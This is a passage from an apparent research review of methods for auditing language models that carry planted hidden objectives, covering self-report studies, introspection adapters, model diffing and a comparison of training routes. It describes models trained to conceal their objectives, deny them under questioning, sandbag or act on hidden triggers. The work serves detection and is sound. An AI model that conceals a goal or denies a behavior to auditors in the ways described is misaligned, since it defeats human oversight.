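The 9 percent rate is low, but Sheshadri and colleagues call it a surprising demonstration of introspection, since these models had no description to repeat. Betley and colleagues had reported the same ability in January 2025, in *Tell me about yourself*. Models they trained on examples of a habit could describe the habit without ever having been trained to report on themselves.

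In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models. They trained one model to prefer gambles, such as an even chance of a large reward, over smaller certain rewards. They trained another to write insecure code, and a third to play a game in which it had to make the other player say a secret word ("ring" or "spring") without saying it itself. They then asked each model about its habit and counted the answers that showed awareness of it. The ranges cover a minimal adapter in one layer and a much larger one across all layers.

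| Habit | Answers showing awareness |
|---|---|
| Choosing gambles | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 82–85% |
| Eliciting "ring" | 66–72% |
| Eliciting "spring" | 56–68% |

These rates are far above 9 percent, but the questions were much easier. One question was whether the gambling model prefers risk or safety, and another was whether the coding model writes secure or insecure code. Each question includes the subject and two possible answers, so a guess would be right about half the time. AuditBench prompts include neither the subject nor any possible answers. The word game is a better comparison because some of its questions called for a dictionary definition of the word the model was trained to elicit, without listing any words.

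A model might also describe itself correctly without having inferred anything from its own conduct. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced most of the self-description by adding one fixed vector to the model's activations. A vector that makes the model more likely to choose risky options may also make it more likely to answer "risk" to any question about preferences. The description would then be accurate because it has the same cause as the habit. This could explain self-reports of a habit that one word sums up, but it is harder to see how it would work for Contextual Optimism, where the model would have to name both the praise and the group of users who get it.

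The ability to self-report was also specific to each habit. The vectors for gambling and for insecure code pointed in largely unrelated directions, and applying one to the other task produced self-aware answers only 10 to 22 percent of the time. So an auditor who finds that a model reports one habit accurately has little reason to assume it would report others.

Broad changes in character can show up in self-ratings too. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on data known to cause broad misalignment and then on data known to reverse it. The misaligned models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and realigned versions did. The researchers conclude that developers can get useful information about a model's safety by querying it. An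 auditor might see from such a rating that something is wrong, but the rating doesn't identify an objective.

### Whether the answer is about the model itself

A model's correct description of itself might only be a description of chatbots in general. *Looking Inward* (2024) argued that models trained to predict their own behavior do more than this. They predicted their behavior better than other models trained on the same data did, and they adjusted their predictions when their behavior changed. The researchers took this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model knows something about itself that it could not have learned from its training data.

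More recent evidence from models without such training is much less favorable. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how twelve models behaved across nine evaluations and asked the models to predict the results. In one evaluation, for example, the models predicted how often they would abandon a correct answer in a given academic subject when the user pushed back. Blandfort and Pawar then asked the models the same question about "capable AI agents in general". The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect linear one.

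| What the model was shown | Its prediction about itself | Its prediction about AI agents in general | Other models' predictions about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behavior no better than asking it about AI in general, and other models' answers about themselves predicted its behavior at least as well as its own did. Frontier models were no better at predicting their own behavior than smaller ones. The only robust effect of asking about "you" was that models flattered themselves. When a high rate of a behavior would be harmful, they put their own rate 15 percentage points below that of a generic agent. Llama 3.3 70B, the model underlying AuditBench, predicted that it would abandon a correct answer 0 percent of the time, so this kind of denial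 occurs before any concealment training.

This result doesn't refute the experiments on gambling and insecure code. Blandfort and Pawar asked the more detailed question of where a tendency is stronger or weaker, and a model might know that it gives in to pressure without knowing in which subjects. They also studied tendencies that arose in ordinary training, whereas Bozoukov and colleagues deliberately planted strong ones. But an unplanned objective in a commercial model would arise in ordinary training, so Blandfort and Pawar's weaker result may be the better guide to it.

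Their control question would be easy to add to AuditBench. If PRISM-4 answers yes when asked whether it flatters users, an auditor could then ask it whether AI assistants in general flatter users. A second yes would mean that the apparent confession is no evidence about PRISM-4 in particular.

### Attempts to make models more honest

The AuditBench investigator's success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 percent when it could steer a model toward honesty. On document-trained models with SFT concealment, the easiest group to audit, the rate fell by 11 points. Sheshadri and colleagues found that steered models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have. The investigator saw a steered and an unsteered reply to each message, noticed the difference, and spent its effort on false leads.

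The way the researchers made the steering vector may explain these false admissions. They took a single pair of texts from *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, by Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (November 2025). Both texts concern a parenting adviser with instructions to play down signs that a child needs help. A user asks whether the adviser is designed to dismiss serious concerns. In the honest text it admits that it is, and in the dishonest text it replies that it has no such goals. The steered activations are

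$$h' = h + 0.75\,(h_{\text{admits}} - h_{\text{denies}})$$

In this pair, the honest answer is also an admission of a harmful design. One pair is not enough to distinguish honesty from a tendency to admit things, so the vector may well have increased both. Adding pairs in which the honest answer is "no" would be an obvious way to separate them.

Training a model to describe itself has worked better. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit, mostly by training on example replies. They then trained a single extra adapter $A$ that makes every copy state its habit when asked:

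$$L(A) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $M$ is the original model, $\Delta_i$ is the weight change that planted habit $i$, $x$ is a general question about unusual behavior, and $y$ is a true first-person description. Only $A$ changes during this training. A further round of DPO trained the adapter to favor accurate reports over invented ones.

The researchers then attached the adapter to AuditBench models that had not been used to train it. They looked closely at two that had learned their behavior from demonstrations, Contextual Optimism and Hardcode Test Cases. Neither had ever disclosed the behavior, even when questioned directly or when researchers tried to trick it. With an adapter attached, they described the behavior in 22 and 26 percent of answers. The demonstrations had therefore left information in the weights that the models could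 describe with some help. The adapter probably didn't supply the descriptions, since in the smaller Qwen3-14B even a constant vector added at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports.

An investigator succeeded in 59 percent of audits with the adapter and 53 percent with the next best tool in that study. That lead may no longer hold, because scaffolded text completion reaches 58 percent in the corrected AuditBench results.

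False reports are a serious problem here too, because the adapter tends to report habits from its training even in models that have none of them. Models that deliberately underperform on tests said so in 33.0 percent of answers, but AuditBench models that don't do this made similar claims in 15.8 percent. The kinds of habits in the adapter's training also affect its reports. Including harmless ones reduced its average rate of correct reports on the more misaligned AuditBench behaviors from 40.5 to 25.6 percent. In *WaXup*, which uses a similar setup with 520 training models, the standard version of the method quickly memorized those models, so high training scores don't necessarily mean that it has learned to report accurately on new ones.

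The adapter may also reveal a demonstration-trained model's hidden behavior without revealing what triggers it. Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on nine models trained to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. Its output described the willingness to comply at least once for seven of the models, but never mentioned the cipher. The researchers note that the cipher names had appeared only in user messages, which the models had not learned to produce. Many other hidden behaviors also depend on something the user says.

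### From a confession to a goal

How far a confession should raise an auditor's confidence depends on how often a model without the goal would make the same statement. Write $G$ for having the goal and $C$ for confessing to it. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(G \mid C)}{P(\neg G \mid C)} = \frac{P(C \mid G)}{P(C \mid \neg G)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(\neg G)}$$

AuditBench estimates $P(C \mid G)$ only if showing the behavior counts as having the goal, and it can't estimate $P(C \mid \neg G)$ because all 56 models show their behavior. That second rate could be high for document-trained models. A model could learn from documents that PRISM-4 favors Russia, give balanced advice, and still state the preference when asked. Similarly, the small models that Berglund and colleagues trained could recite Pangolin's task but not perform it. If models that learned the description but not the goal also confessed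 51 percent of the time, the first ratio on the right would be 1, and a confession would be no evidence of the goal.

A correct confession is rarer from a model trained on demonstrations than from one trained on synthetic documents, but it is more informative. The demonstrations contain no statement of the objective for the model to repeat, so its description must come from what the demonstrations changed, unless the model guessed or gave a generic account of chatbots.

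If models without the goal never confess, then one answer without a confession multiplies the odds that a model has the goal by $1 - P(C \mid G)$. With the rates before concealment training, that factor is 0.49 for document-trained models and 0.91 for demonstration-trained ones. After KTO it is about 0.98 and 0.99 respectively, so an answer without a confession is almost no evidence that the model lacks the goal. Asking fifty questions doesn't solve the problem, because a model that cannot describe its goal won't reveal it in any of its answers.

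A goal that developed through reinforcement learning, without documents describing it, would probably resemble one planted through demonstrations. The model could pursue the goal consistently and still sincerely deny having a hidden objective whenever asked.

A model can also report its habits without reporting the goal behind them. Shenoy and colleagues attached their adapter to the Llama version of the reward-model-sycophancy model and asked it 100 general questions. It reported 16 of its 52 biases, compared with 2 without the adapter, and one of the 16 was a bias it had never practiced. It never reported trying to please reward models, although its training documents discuss at length how language models come to exploit reward models' mistakes. The researchers had trained the adapter to report one behavior per model, usually a habit, so it may have learned to report only habits.

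## Detectors that compare the model with its untrained version

A model trained on demonstrations often cannot describe its objective, which limits what an auditor can learn by asking. Model diffing doesn't depend on the model's description of itself. The auditor compares the model with the planted objective to its base model, and any systematic difference must come from the training in between.

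Training a model to have a hidden objective changes more than the objective. With PRISM-4, which is loyal to Russia, comparing the model with its untrained version could reveal only a topic, such as sanctions and energy policy, or a piece of training text, such as a passage from a fictional audit report. It could also reveal the objective itself, a preference for Russian interests when giving advice. An auditor of a commercial model needs to find the objective, and there may be no training text that states it.

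| Method | What the auditor needs | What it mostly recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | Activations of both models | The topic, and sometimes a preference |
| Logit differences | Next-token scores from both models | Words related to the topic |
| Contrastive decoding | Next-token probabilities from both models | Training text |
| Rank truncation | Weights of both models | The model's own description of its behavior |
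| Adversarial decoding | Next-token probabilities from the planted model and a reference | Words related to the behavior |
| Perplexity differencing | Completions from the planted model, and their probabilities under it and a reference | Training text and learned behavior |
| Comparison of replies | Ordinary chat access to both models | Visible behavior, including side effects |

### Activation differences on unrelated text

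The most influential method looks for traces of training where there should be none. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran planted models and their base models on 10,000 samples of web text unrelated to the planted material. At the middle layer, they subtracted one model's activations from the other's and averaged the result separately for each of the first five token positions:

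$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[h_j^{\text{planted}}(x^{(n)}) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x^{(n)})\right]$$

Here $x^{(n)}$ is the $n$-th text, $j$ is the position and $N$ is 10,000. Differences specific to one text largely cancel in the average, leaving a constant shift that training added to the model's activations regardless of the text.

The researchers translated this shift into words with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which usually worked better. Patchscope uses a prompt that repeats each word after an arrow. The researchers replaced the activation at the last token with a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$, and the model continued the pattern with a word that fits the vector. They also steered the planted model with $\bar\delta_j$, using the largest multiple that left the text coherent.

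In a small Gemma model trained on documents with false facts about cakes, the most likely Patchscope token was "Culinary". When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced a heading about a cake-baking method. Across the models, 20 to 80 percent of the top Patchscope tokens at the best position were relevant to the training.

A later paper on hidden triggers, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), also decodes the average difference with the Jacobian lens, so that the resulting words reflect how that difference affects the output.

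Minder and colleagues tested 33 model organisms, most of them trained on documents:

| What the model learned | Models | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| One of five sets of false facts | 20 | Synthetic documents |
| Harmful medical, financial or sports advice | 6 | Demonstrations |
| A guessing game with a secret word | 6 | Demonstrations |
| A love of cats | 1 | Sequences of numbers |

They gave the decoded tokens, along with steered and unsteered replies to 20 prompts, to an investigator agent based on GPT-5. The agent could also send up to five prompts to both models. A grader scored its description of the training from 1 to 5. The agent scored at least 2 on 91 percent of the models and at least 4 on 30 percent. An agent with 50 prompts but without the activation differences scored at least 2 on 39 percent and at least 4 on 1 percent. With the activation differences but no prompts of its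 own, the agent scored at least 2 on 82 percent and at least 4 on 24 percent.

The 91 percent figure mostly measures success at identifying the topic. For models trained on documents, a grade of 2 required identifying only the general subject, such as baking advice, while higher grades required identifying specific false facts. An auditor who learned only that PRISM-4's training concerned sanctions would know which topic to investigate but not which side the model favors.

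These results can't isolate the effect of the training route, because no objective was trained by both routes and the grading rules differ by type of model. They do show that the method can work on models trained on demonstrations as well as on documents. For three of the six models trained on harmful advice, the activation differences alone revealed the bad data or unusual behavior. On the guessing game, plain questioning worked very well too, because the models openly described the game.

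The cat model is the most informative of the 33. Its training data consisted of numbers, with no text about cats for the method to reproduce, yet Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the agent identified the preference for cats without sending a prompt. The method had therefore recovered something the model learned. One model is little evidence, but it is enough to show that activation differences can reveal more than training text.

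*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence on demonstration-trained models. It applies a tool from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which describes an activation vector in ordinary language, to differences between two models. The main test used versions of the guessing game in four base models, with 20 secret words in each. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of these models. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, so the trace was present before the model had a question to answer.

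The tool did less well on three models trained on harmful advice. Its average grade was 2.67 out of 5, compared with 3.55 for the method of Minder and colleagues, 3.18 for activation oracles and 1.80 for questioning alone. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that the descriptions usually opened with a genre label, such as "blog article", and mentioned the subject only in passing. The investigator treated the recurring label as the main finding.

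### Why unrelated text contains a trace

Minder and colleagues explain the trace as overfitting. If every training document concerns baking, a model can lower its loss by leaning toward baking before it has read anything. To test this, they removed the shift while the planted model was running. Let $P$ be the projection onto the direction of $\bar\delta$. The altered activation takes its component in that direction from the base model and everything else from the planted model:

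$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{planted}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

Removing the shift made all three tested models worse at predicting the training documents. Two of the three became better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the shift were overfitting. Swapping activations along any direction disrupted the third model, so its result is hard to interpret.

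The trace therefore depends on how uniform the training data is. Training on a moderately specialized field left a weaker trace, and chat training on varied data left little or none. In another test, the researchers compared models that had planted objectives with versions from before any chat training, so the difference also included all of the chat training. The agent's grades did not change significantly. An auditor can therefore work without the exact base model, but only because planting left a much stronger trace than ordinary training does.

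Adding unrelated web pages to the documents weakened the trace. The researchers kept 40,000 documents and added up to 80,000 web pages. One page for every ten documents reduced the trace substantially, and with equal numbers of each, no agent's average grade rose above 2. In the small Llama model, the trace fell to the level of the base model at the lowest ratio of web pages to documents, but the model also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the reduction. Szablewski and colleagues later found that mixing in unrelated data does not reliably hide the traces.

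### Words and sentences recovered from the output

Some methods get similar information without reading activations. A model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, subtract the base model's logit for a token $v$ from the planted model's:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{planted}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

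A typical run covers the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 unrelated texts. At each position, the method lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then counts how often each token appears across the lists. This can detect a word that training made more likely, but not likely enough for the model to write. The method found more relevant tokens than activation differences did at every ratio of documents to unrelated text that the researchers tried, and it also led to better guesses by an investigator agent.

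Kocher and colleagues applied this method to the Llama version of the reward-model-sycophancy model and found tokens related to at least a third of its 52 biases. For example, "chocolate" matches the bias toward adding chocolate to recipes. When they used Spanish text, color words rose, which matches a bias toward mentioning colors in Spanish replies. This bias was one of the held-out biases, which the model had only read about.

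However, the tokens usually identify when a bias applies rather than what the bias is. For example, "Kotlin" is a programming language, and the planted bias is to avoid a particular feature of it. The researchers could match the token to the bias because they had the list of biases. Several of the highest-ranked tokens were versions of "AI", which fits the common theme of the biases but doesn't reveal that the model tries to please reward models.

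The method also picks up the format of the training data. For a model trained on documents about baking and computer code, the researchers grouped the raised tokens by which ones tended to rise together. One group was almost entirely word fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents. "Track" ranked first in another group, and many of the documents contained tracking numbers.

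Contrastive decoding turns the same kind of difference into whole passages. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, let the planted model continue an empty prompt or a single word such as "The", without chat formatting. At each step they chose the next token with a modified probability:

$$\log p_{\text{new}}(v) = (1+\beta)\log p_{\text{planted}}(v) - \beta \log p_{\text{base}}(v) + \text{constant}$$

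With their usual setting of $\beta = 1$, a token's weight is the square of its probability in the planted model, divided by its probability in the base model. An ordinary word with a probability of 0.40 in both models has a weight of 0.40. A word whose probability rose from 0.01 to 0.10 has a weight of 1, so it becomes the more likely choice. Another rule excludes tokens with a very low probability in the planted model, since these could otherwise get the highest weight just because their probability in the base model is even lower.

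On 20 document-trained models, the recovered text often contained exact drug names, vote counts and measurements from the invented documents. The researchers graded it on a scale where a 4 requires at least two specific facts. Contrastive decoding averaged 4 or more on 16 of the 20 models, whereas the activation-difference method averaged 2.42 across all of them. Without the subtraction, the average for the largest model, Qwen3-32B, fell to 1.82, but a small Gemma model still scored 3.71, so it produced many of the planted facts even without that step.

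The text also featured a Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who was a baking researcher in one model's output, the chair of a drug-approval committee in another's and an expert on Roman concrete in a third's. The Claude model that wrote the training documents had reused the name, as happened with Carlos Mendoza in the auditing game. The name appeared in 25 to 56 percent of the documents in four of the five collections. Contrastive decoding recovers the content of the training documents, including details unrelated to the planted fact.

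Brzozowski and colleagues also recovered prompt templates and made-up names from models trained on existing sets of reasoning problems, so the method isn't limited to models trained on fictional articles. But text recovered from a model trained on demonstrations would be examples of the behavior, not a statement of the objective.

### Keeping the largest part of the weight change

Rank truncation works on the weights and tries to undo concealment training. It starts from the change in each weight matrix, $\Delta W = W_{\text{planted}} - W_{\text{base}}$. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes this change as a sum of simple parts:

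$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots \geq \sigma_r$$

Each part responds to one direction $v_i$ in the matrix's input and adds to the output in one direction $u_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of that effect. The auditor keeps only the strongest part and adds it back to the base model:

$$W_{\text{truncated}} = W_{\text{base}} + \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$$

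After doing this for every matrix that training changed, the auditor questions the resulting model. In the AuditBench experiment, the method's developers asked 15 general questions about unusual traits. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses at the hidden behavior, and a separate model judged whether any guess was right.

The idea came from the stable rank of the weight changes, which measures how many directions contribute substantially to a matrix:

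$$\text{stable rank}(\Delta W) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

A matrix with singular values 10, 3 and 1 has a stable rank of $110/100 = 1.1$, because nearly all of its effect is in one direction. If the three values were equal, the stable rank would be 3. The developers examined a document-trained AuditBench model and found that most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2. They guessed that the strongest part produced the planted behavior and the weaker parts produced the concealment, and that truncation would therefore remove the concealment and leave the behavior.

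One of their examples fits this guess. A model with the planted behavior Contextual Optimism, which means giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, first answered that it sometimes hedges too much. After truncation, it answered that it might be too agreeable with users who have certain affiliations or credentials, which is close to the planted behavior but doesn't identify Anthropic.

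Truncation led to a correct guess for 85 to 98 percent of document-trained models but only 18 to 38 percent of demonstration-trained ones. The second range is close to what ordinary questioning achieves. Success was high for Defer-To-Users and Emotional Bond, which appear in many conversations, and low for behaviors with narrow triggers, such as Data Poisoning and Reward Wireheading.

The developers suggest two reasons for the gap between the routes. The first is the models' self-knowledge before concealment training. Truncation can at best restore the model to that stage, when document-trained models already confessed far more often. The second is the geometry of the weight changes, which had lower stable ranks in document-trained models. This may make the planted behavior easier to separate from the concealment in those models. In demonstration-trained models, the strongest part of the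 weight change may contain some of both.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by using the same 15 questions on demonstration-trained models that never had concealment training. If the success rate stayed low, self-knowledge would be the main limit, because these models would have no concealment for truncation to separate out. If it rose sharply, geometry would be the better explanation.

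The amount of training could also matter. Document-trained AuditBench models received almost seven times as many weight updates as demonstration-trained ones while acquiring their behavior. Regardless of what the texts contained, the extra updates may have made the planted change large enough to dominate the change from later concealment training.

*Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring* gives some independent support for the geometric idea. It reports that the strongest directions in a weight change correspond to trained behaviors, and that monitoring them detects the use of a hidden trigger almost perfectly. But this method recognizes a behavior while it happens, which is easier than getting the model to describe it.

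Truncation worked poorly on the Llama model trained for reward-model sycophancy. With one part of each weight change, the investigator identified none of the 52 biases. With two or three parts, it identified three biases, and it mentioned reward models as a possible cause only with three parts. The stable ranks were much higher in this model, as one would expect after training on many biases. This model is also the planted model closest to having an objective in the strict sense. A goal that affects many kinds of behavior may be spread across the weights in a similar way, so AuditBench, with one behavior per model, is a favorable setting for this method.

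The associated paper, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, adds a method called adversarial decoding. Like contrastive decoding, it amplifies the difference between the planted model's next-token predictions and those of a reference model. This is meant to bring out words about the hidden behavior that the planted model assigns some probability but rarely writes. The paper reports that the method performs as well as rank truncation.

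Adversarial decoding needs less access because the auditor uses next-token probabilities, not the weights. The paper calls it black-box, although many commercial services don't provide those probabilities in full. The method can also work without the base model if the auditor uses a reference with a safety prompt. The comparison is then between two ways of responding, so it no longer isolates what the planting changed.

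### Ranking completions by how unusual they are

Perplexity differencing lets the planted model write freely and then searches the results for text that another model finds surprising. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text $y$ of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right)$$

If a model gave every token a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2. The auditor takes about 10,000 openings of three tokens each from ordinary text and has the planted model continue each one for up to 100 tokens. The opening can stand alone or begin the assistant's reply to the message "Tell me anything". The auditor then ranks the completions by

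$$D(y) = \text{PPL}_{\text{reference}}(y) - \text{PPL}_{\text{planted}}(y)$$

Text that is natural to the planted model but strange to the reference rises to the top, where the auditor reads it.

The developers tried this on 76 model organisms with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The top 100 completions contained revealing text for the large majority, including models whose behavior was supposed to appear only after a trigger. When the trigger was supposed to produce an exact sentence, that sentence usually ranked first, even though the openings didn't contain the trigger.

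Some of this text was memorized, but some reflected behavior that the training data did not contain. The clearest evidence comes from models that were trained on a narrow kind of harmful advice and became misaligned in other ways. Their top completions included misaligned statements on subjects outside the training data, so the models could not have been copying them. In a variation of the method, tested on the Secret Loyalty model, the developers had the base model write the completions and looked for those to which the planted model assigned low probability. Several mentioned the United States, which suggests a changed preference, though not loyalty to Russia in particular.

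On AuditBench, an investigator with the top-ranked completions succeeded in 73 percent of audits on average and came close to the maximum on document-trained models. The four groups of models count equally, so success on demonstration-trained models must have averaged roughly 50 percent. The method seems useful for both routes. The higher score on document-trained models could come from memorized text as well as behavior, because a sentence describing PRISM-4's habit would help the investigator at least as much as an example of it.

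Results were almost as good when the reference was OLMo-3-7B, which comes from another family and is much smaller than the Llama models. An auditor without the base model could therefore still use the method, as long as they can prefill the planted model's answers and see its token probabilities.

The detector failed on some subtle behaviors. For models trained to underperform deliberately, the completions showed no sign of the underperformance, and in one case they revealed only a habit of using double negatives that researchers had added as a distraction. For a model trained by the same number-sequence method to prefer cats, the completions mentioned cats about as rarely as usual, although one at the top of a list did reveal the preference. Activation differences had easily identified such a preference, so a planted preference can be detectable in a model's activations while having almost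 no effect on the text it writes.

An even simpler method compares only the models' replies. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, sent the same 1,000 real user requests to both models, had a language model list how each pair of replies differed, and grouped the differences that recurred. This method revealed that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, although the difference appeared in only 3.4 percent of the replies used for checking.

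The comparison missed a model trained to assume that the user is a woman, because the assumption rarely affected its replies. Perplexity differencing gave no clear signal for a model of this kind either. Kempf and colleagues instead found that the planted model wrote shorter, less detailed replies and made more factual errors. These differences from the base model were real, but they were side effects of the training.

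*Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports a similar result. Automated agents compared a base model with one trained to have a secret behavior, and they found differences but not the secret behavior. The post attributes this to the model organism rather than the agents, which is reasonable if the training changed many other things more than the behavior it was meant to plant.

### Natural-language descriptions on AuditBench

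An informal test in 2026 applied natural-language activation descriptions to 84 AuditBench models, the 56 with concealment training and their 28 counterparts without it. The tool read only the planted model's activations, but it had been trained to describe activations from the unmodified Llama, so it already contained some information about the base model.

A classifier read a selection of the descriptions and tried to pick the planted behavior from the list of fourteen. This is easier than an open audit, where nobody has such a list. Random guessing would score about 0.07. Using the descriptions of single replies from which the tool rebuilt the activations least accurately, the classifier scored 0.40 on models without concealment training, 0.31 after SFT and 0.00 after KTO. With the same kind of descriptions from longer conversations, it scored 0.18 without concealment training and 0.08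 after KTO.

The longer conversations helped most with behaviors that appear only in particular situations. For Reward Wireheading, which appears when the model writes a reward function, the score rose from 0 to 0.34. The activations were therefore more useful when the model had a chance to show the behavior, as Marks and colleagues had found with a sparse autoencoder.

The test used five runs per model and did not report separate scores for documents and demonstrations, so it can't be used to estimate how the choice between them affects detection. The classifier was also given a fixed set of descriptions, whereas agents in the original study of the tool could choose what to examine. The low scores after KTO could be due to this restriction as much as to a lack of information in the activations.

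## Same behavior strength, different training

A model that brings up submarines in most conversations about war is easier to detect than one that does so occasionally. If the first model learned its habit from documents and the second from demonstrations, a detector's higher score on the first could be due to the stronger habit, the documents, or both. AuditBench doesn't separate these explanations, because its versions of each behavior differ in strength as well as in training method. Szablewski and colleagues trained their models to show the behavior at roughly equal strength before applying any detector, so their study comes closest to measuring the effect of training method directly.

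The study covered 54 models in its July 2026 version and 61 in its October version. The seven new models use a second base model and have the false beliefs about cakes. The October version also adds 96 models that learned a trait by copying another model's replies. All of them have about one billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for the Llama models in AuditBench.

### Three traits and seven training methods

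The traits are the false beliefs about baking, the preference for Italian dishes and the fixation on submarines. The baking models recommend, for example, butter straight from the freezer and a quarter cup of vanilla extract. The researchers used four kinds of training data:

| Training | Data | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Texts that convey the trait indirectly | Alone, or mixed with as many web pages |
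| Demonstrations | A request and a reply that shows the trait | Alone, or mixed with as many ordinary exchanges |
| Preference pairs | A request and two replies that differ only in the trait | Alone, or mixed with as many ordinary pairs |
| Integrated | Preference pairs placed inside the original training data | One version |

The preference pairs are for DPO, the method used in the Llama replication of the reward-model experiment. DPO raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. If two replies describe the same naval blockade and only the preferred one mentions submarines, the effects of their shared content largely cancel, and DPO mostly trains the model to mention submarines. Demonstration training raises the probability of the whole reply, including its tone and phrasing. The researchers built the demonstrations from the preferred replies, so the two methods share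 their target text and differ in the loss.

Integrated training removes the separate planting stage. It requires a model whose original training data are public, such as OLMo 2. OLMo's developers first trained it on example conversations and then ran DPO on 378,301 preference pairs. Szablewski and colleagues started from the checkpoint before DPO, altered or added between 1.2 and 2.4 percent of the pairs to carry the trait, and reran the whole stage. The model therefore learned about submarines while it was learning to be helpful. For the other six methods, they planted the trait in the finished OLMo, which they call post-hoc training.

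The second base model is Google's Gemma 3. Its original data are not public, so the researchers added a round of DPO on OLMo's data and integrated the trait into that round. The integrated Gemma models are therefore a weaker imitation of a trait that arises in ordinary training.

In AuditBench, the document-trained models had far more training than the others, but the document-trained models here had fewer training texts. The OLMo models trained on 224 to 1,440 texts in the document runs and 1,040 to 6,720 in the demonstration runs, counting the unrelated texts in the mixed versions. Some document runs used a learning rate several times higher, so the number of texts is only a rough guide to how much training changed the weights. Still, any advantage of documents in this study can't come from a larger number of examples.

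### How the researchers matched the models

For each trait, the integrated model served as the reference. The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the length of training for the other six methods, aiming for a behavior strength within 6 percentage points of it. They measured strength on about 400 prompts that they had kept out of training and that gave the model an occasion to show the trait, such as questions about baking a cake. A language model judged whether each reply showed it. The OLMo models reached these strengths, in percent:

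| Training | Cake beliefs | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 3.8 | 18.2 |
| Integrated | 28.7 | 15.4 | 73.1 |
| Preference pairs, alone | 25.7 | 16.4 | 71.3 |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 24.8 | 15.3 | 73.7 |
| Demonstrations, alone | 26.8 | 14.8 | 72.8 |
| Demonstrations, mixed | 29.2 | 14.2 | 70.7 |
| Documents, alone | 20.2 | 14.9 | 76.3 |
| Documents, mixed | 20.2 | 14.9 | 71.0 |

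Behavior strength matches closely for Italian food and submarines. For the cake beliefs, the two document-trained models are 8.5 points below the reference, outside the intended range. They show the beliefs at most about three quarters as often as the demonstration-trained models, which should make them somewhat harder to detect.

The numbers for Italian food are also less certain. On labeled examples, the judge was right about 99 percent of the time for cakes and submarines but 89 percent of the time for Italian food, because it is harder to decide whether a reply favors a cuisine than whether it mentions a submarine. The true rate is near 15 percent, so errors of that size could hide real differences between models.

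A model that shows its trait on relevant prompts might also show it where it doesn't belong. To measure this leakage, the researchers sent each model 500 general prompts. Leakage was low, at most 2.5 percent among the OLMo models in the table.

They also ran a black-box check, in which an investigator saw no output from a white-box tool. It tried to guess what was unusual about each model from ordinary replies to 20 prompts unrelated to any of the traits. If the investigator could guess the trait from these replies, a later success with an activation oracle would prove little about the oracle. The guesses were mostly wrong, so nearly all models passed.

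The two OLMo models trained on documents about submarines failed. Several of the 20 prompts, such as "What do you want to talk about?", leave the subject open, and a model with a strong association might choose submarines. Both models also leaked more on general prompts (1.6 and 2.5 percent) than most of the demonstration-trained submarine models did. The researchers left both models out of the main results, and the October version also leaves out their Gemma counterparts.

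Excluding these models makes sense in a study of white-box tools, but it greatly weakens the comparison between documents and demonstrations. The submarine trait was the strongest and the one some tools detected most easily. Without it, the comparison depends on the cake beliefs, where the strengths don't quite match, and on Italian food, where the trait is weak. The exclusion also removes the case in which documents made a trait most visible. If training on documents tends to make a trait appear in unrelated conversations, a comparison of the remaining models underestimates how much easier such training makes detection.

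### Documents and demonstrations side by side

All the main results compare a model's activations with those of a common ancestor, the checkpoint from before preference training. For OLMo, the difference therefore includes the ordinary effects of preference training as well as the trait. This makes the comparison between the integrated and post-hoc models fair, because both have been through that stage.

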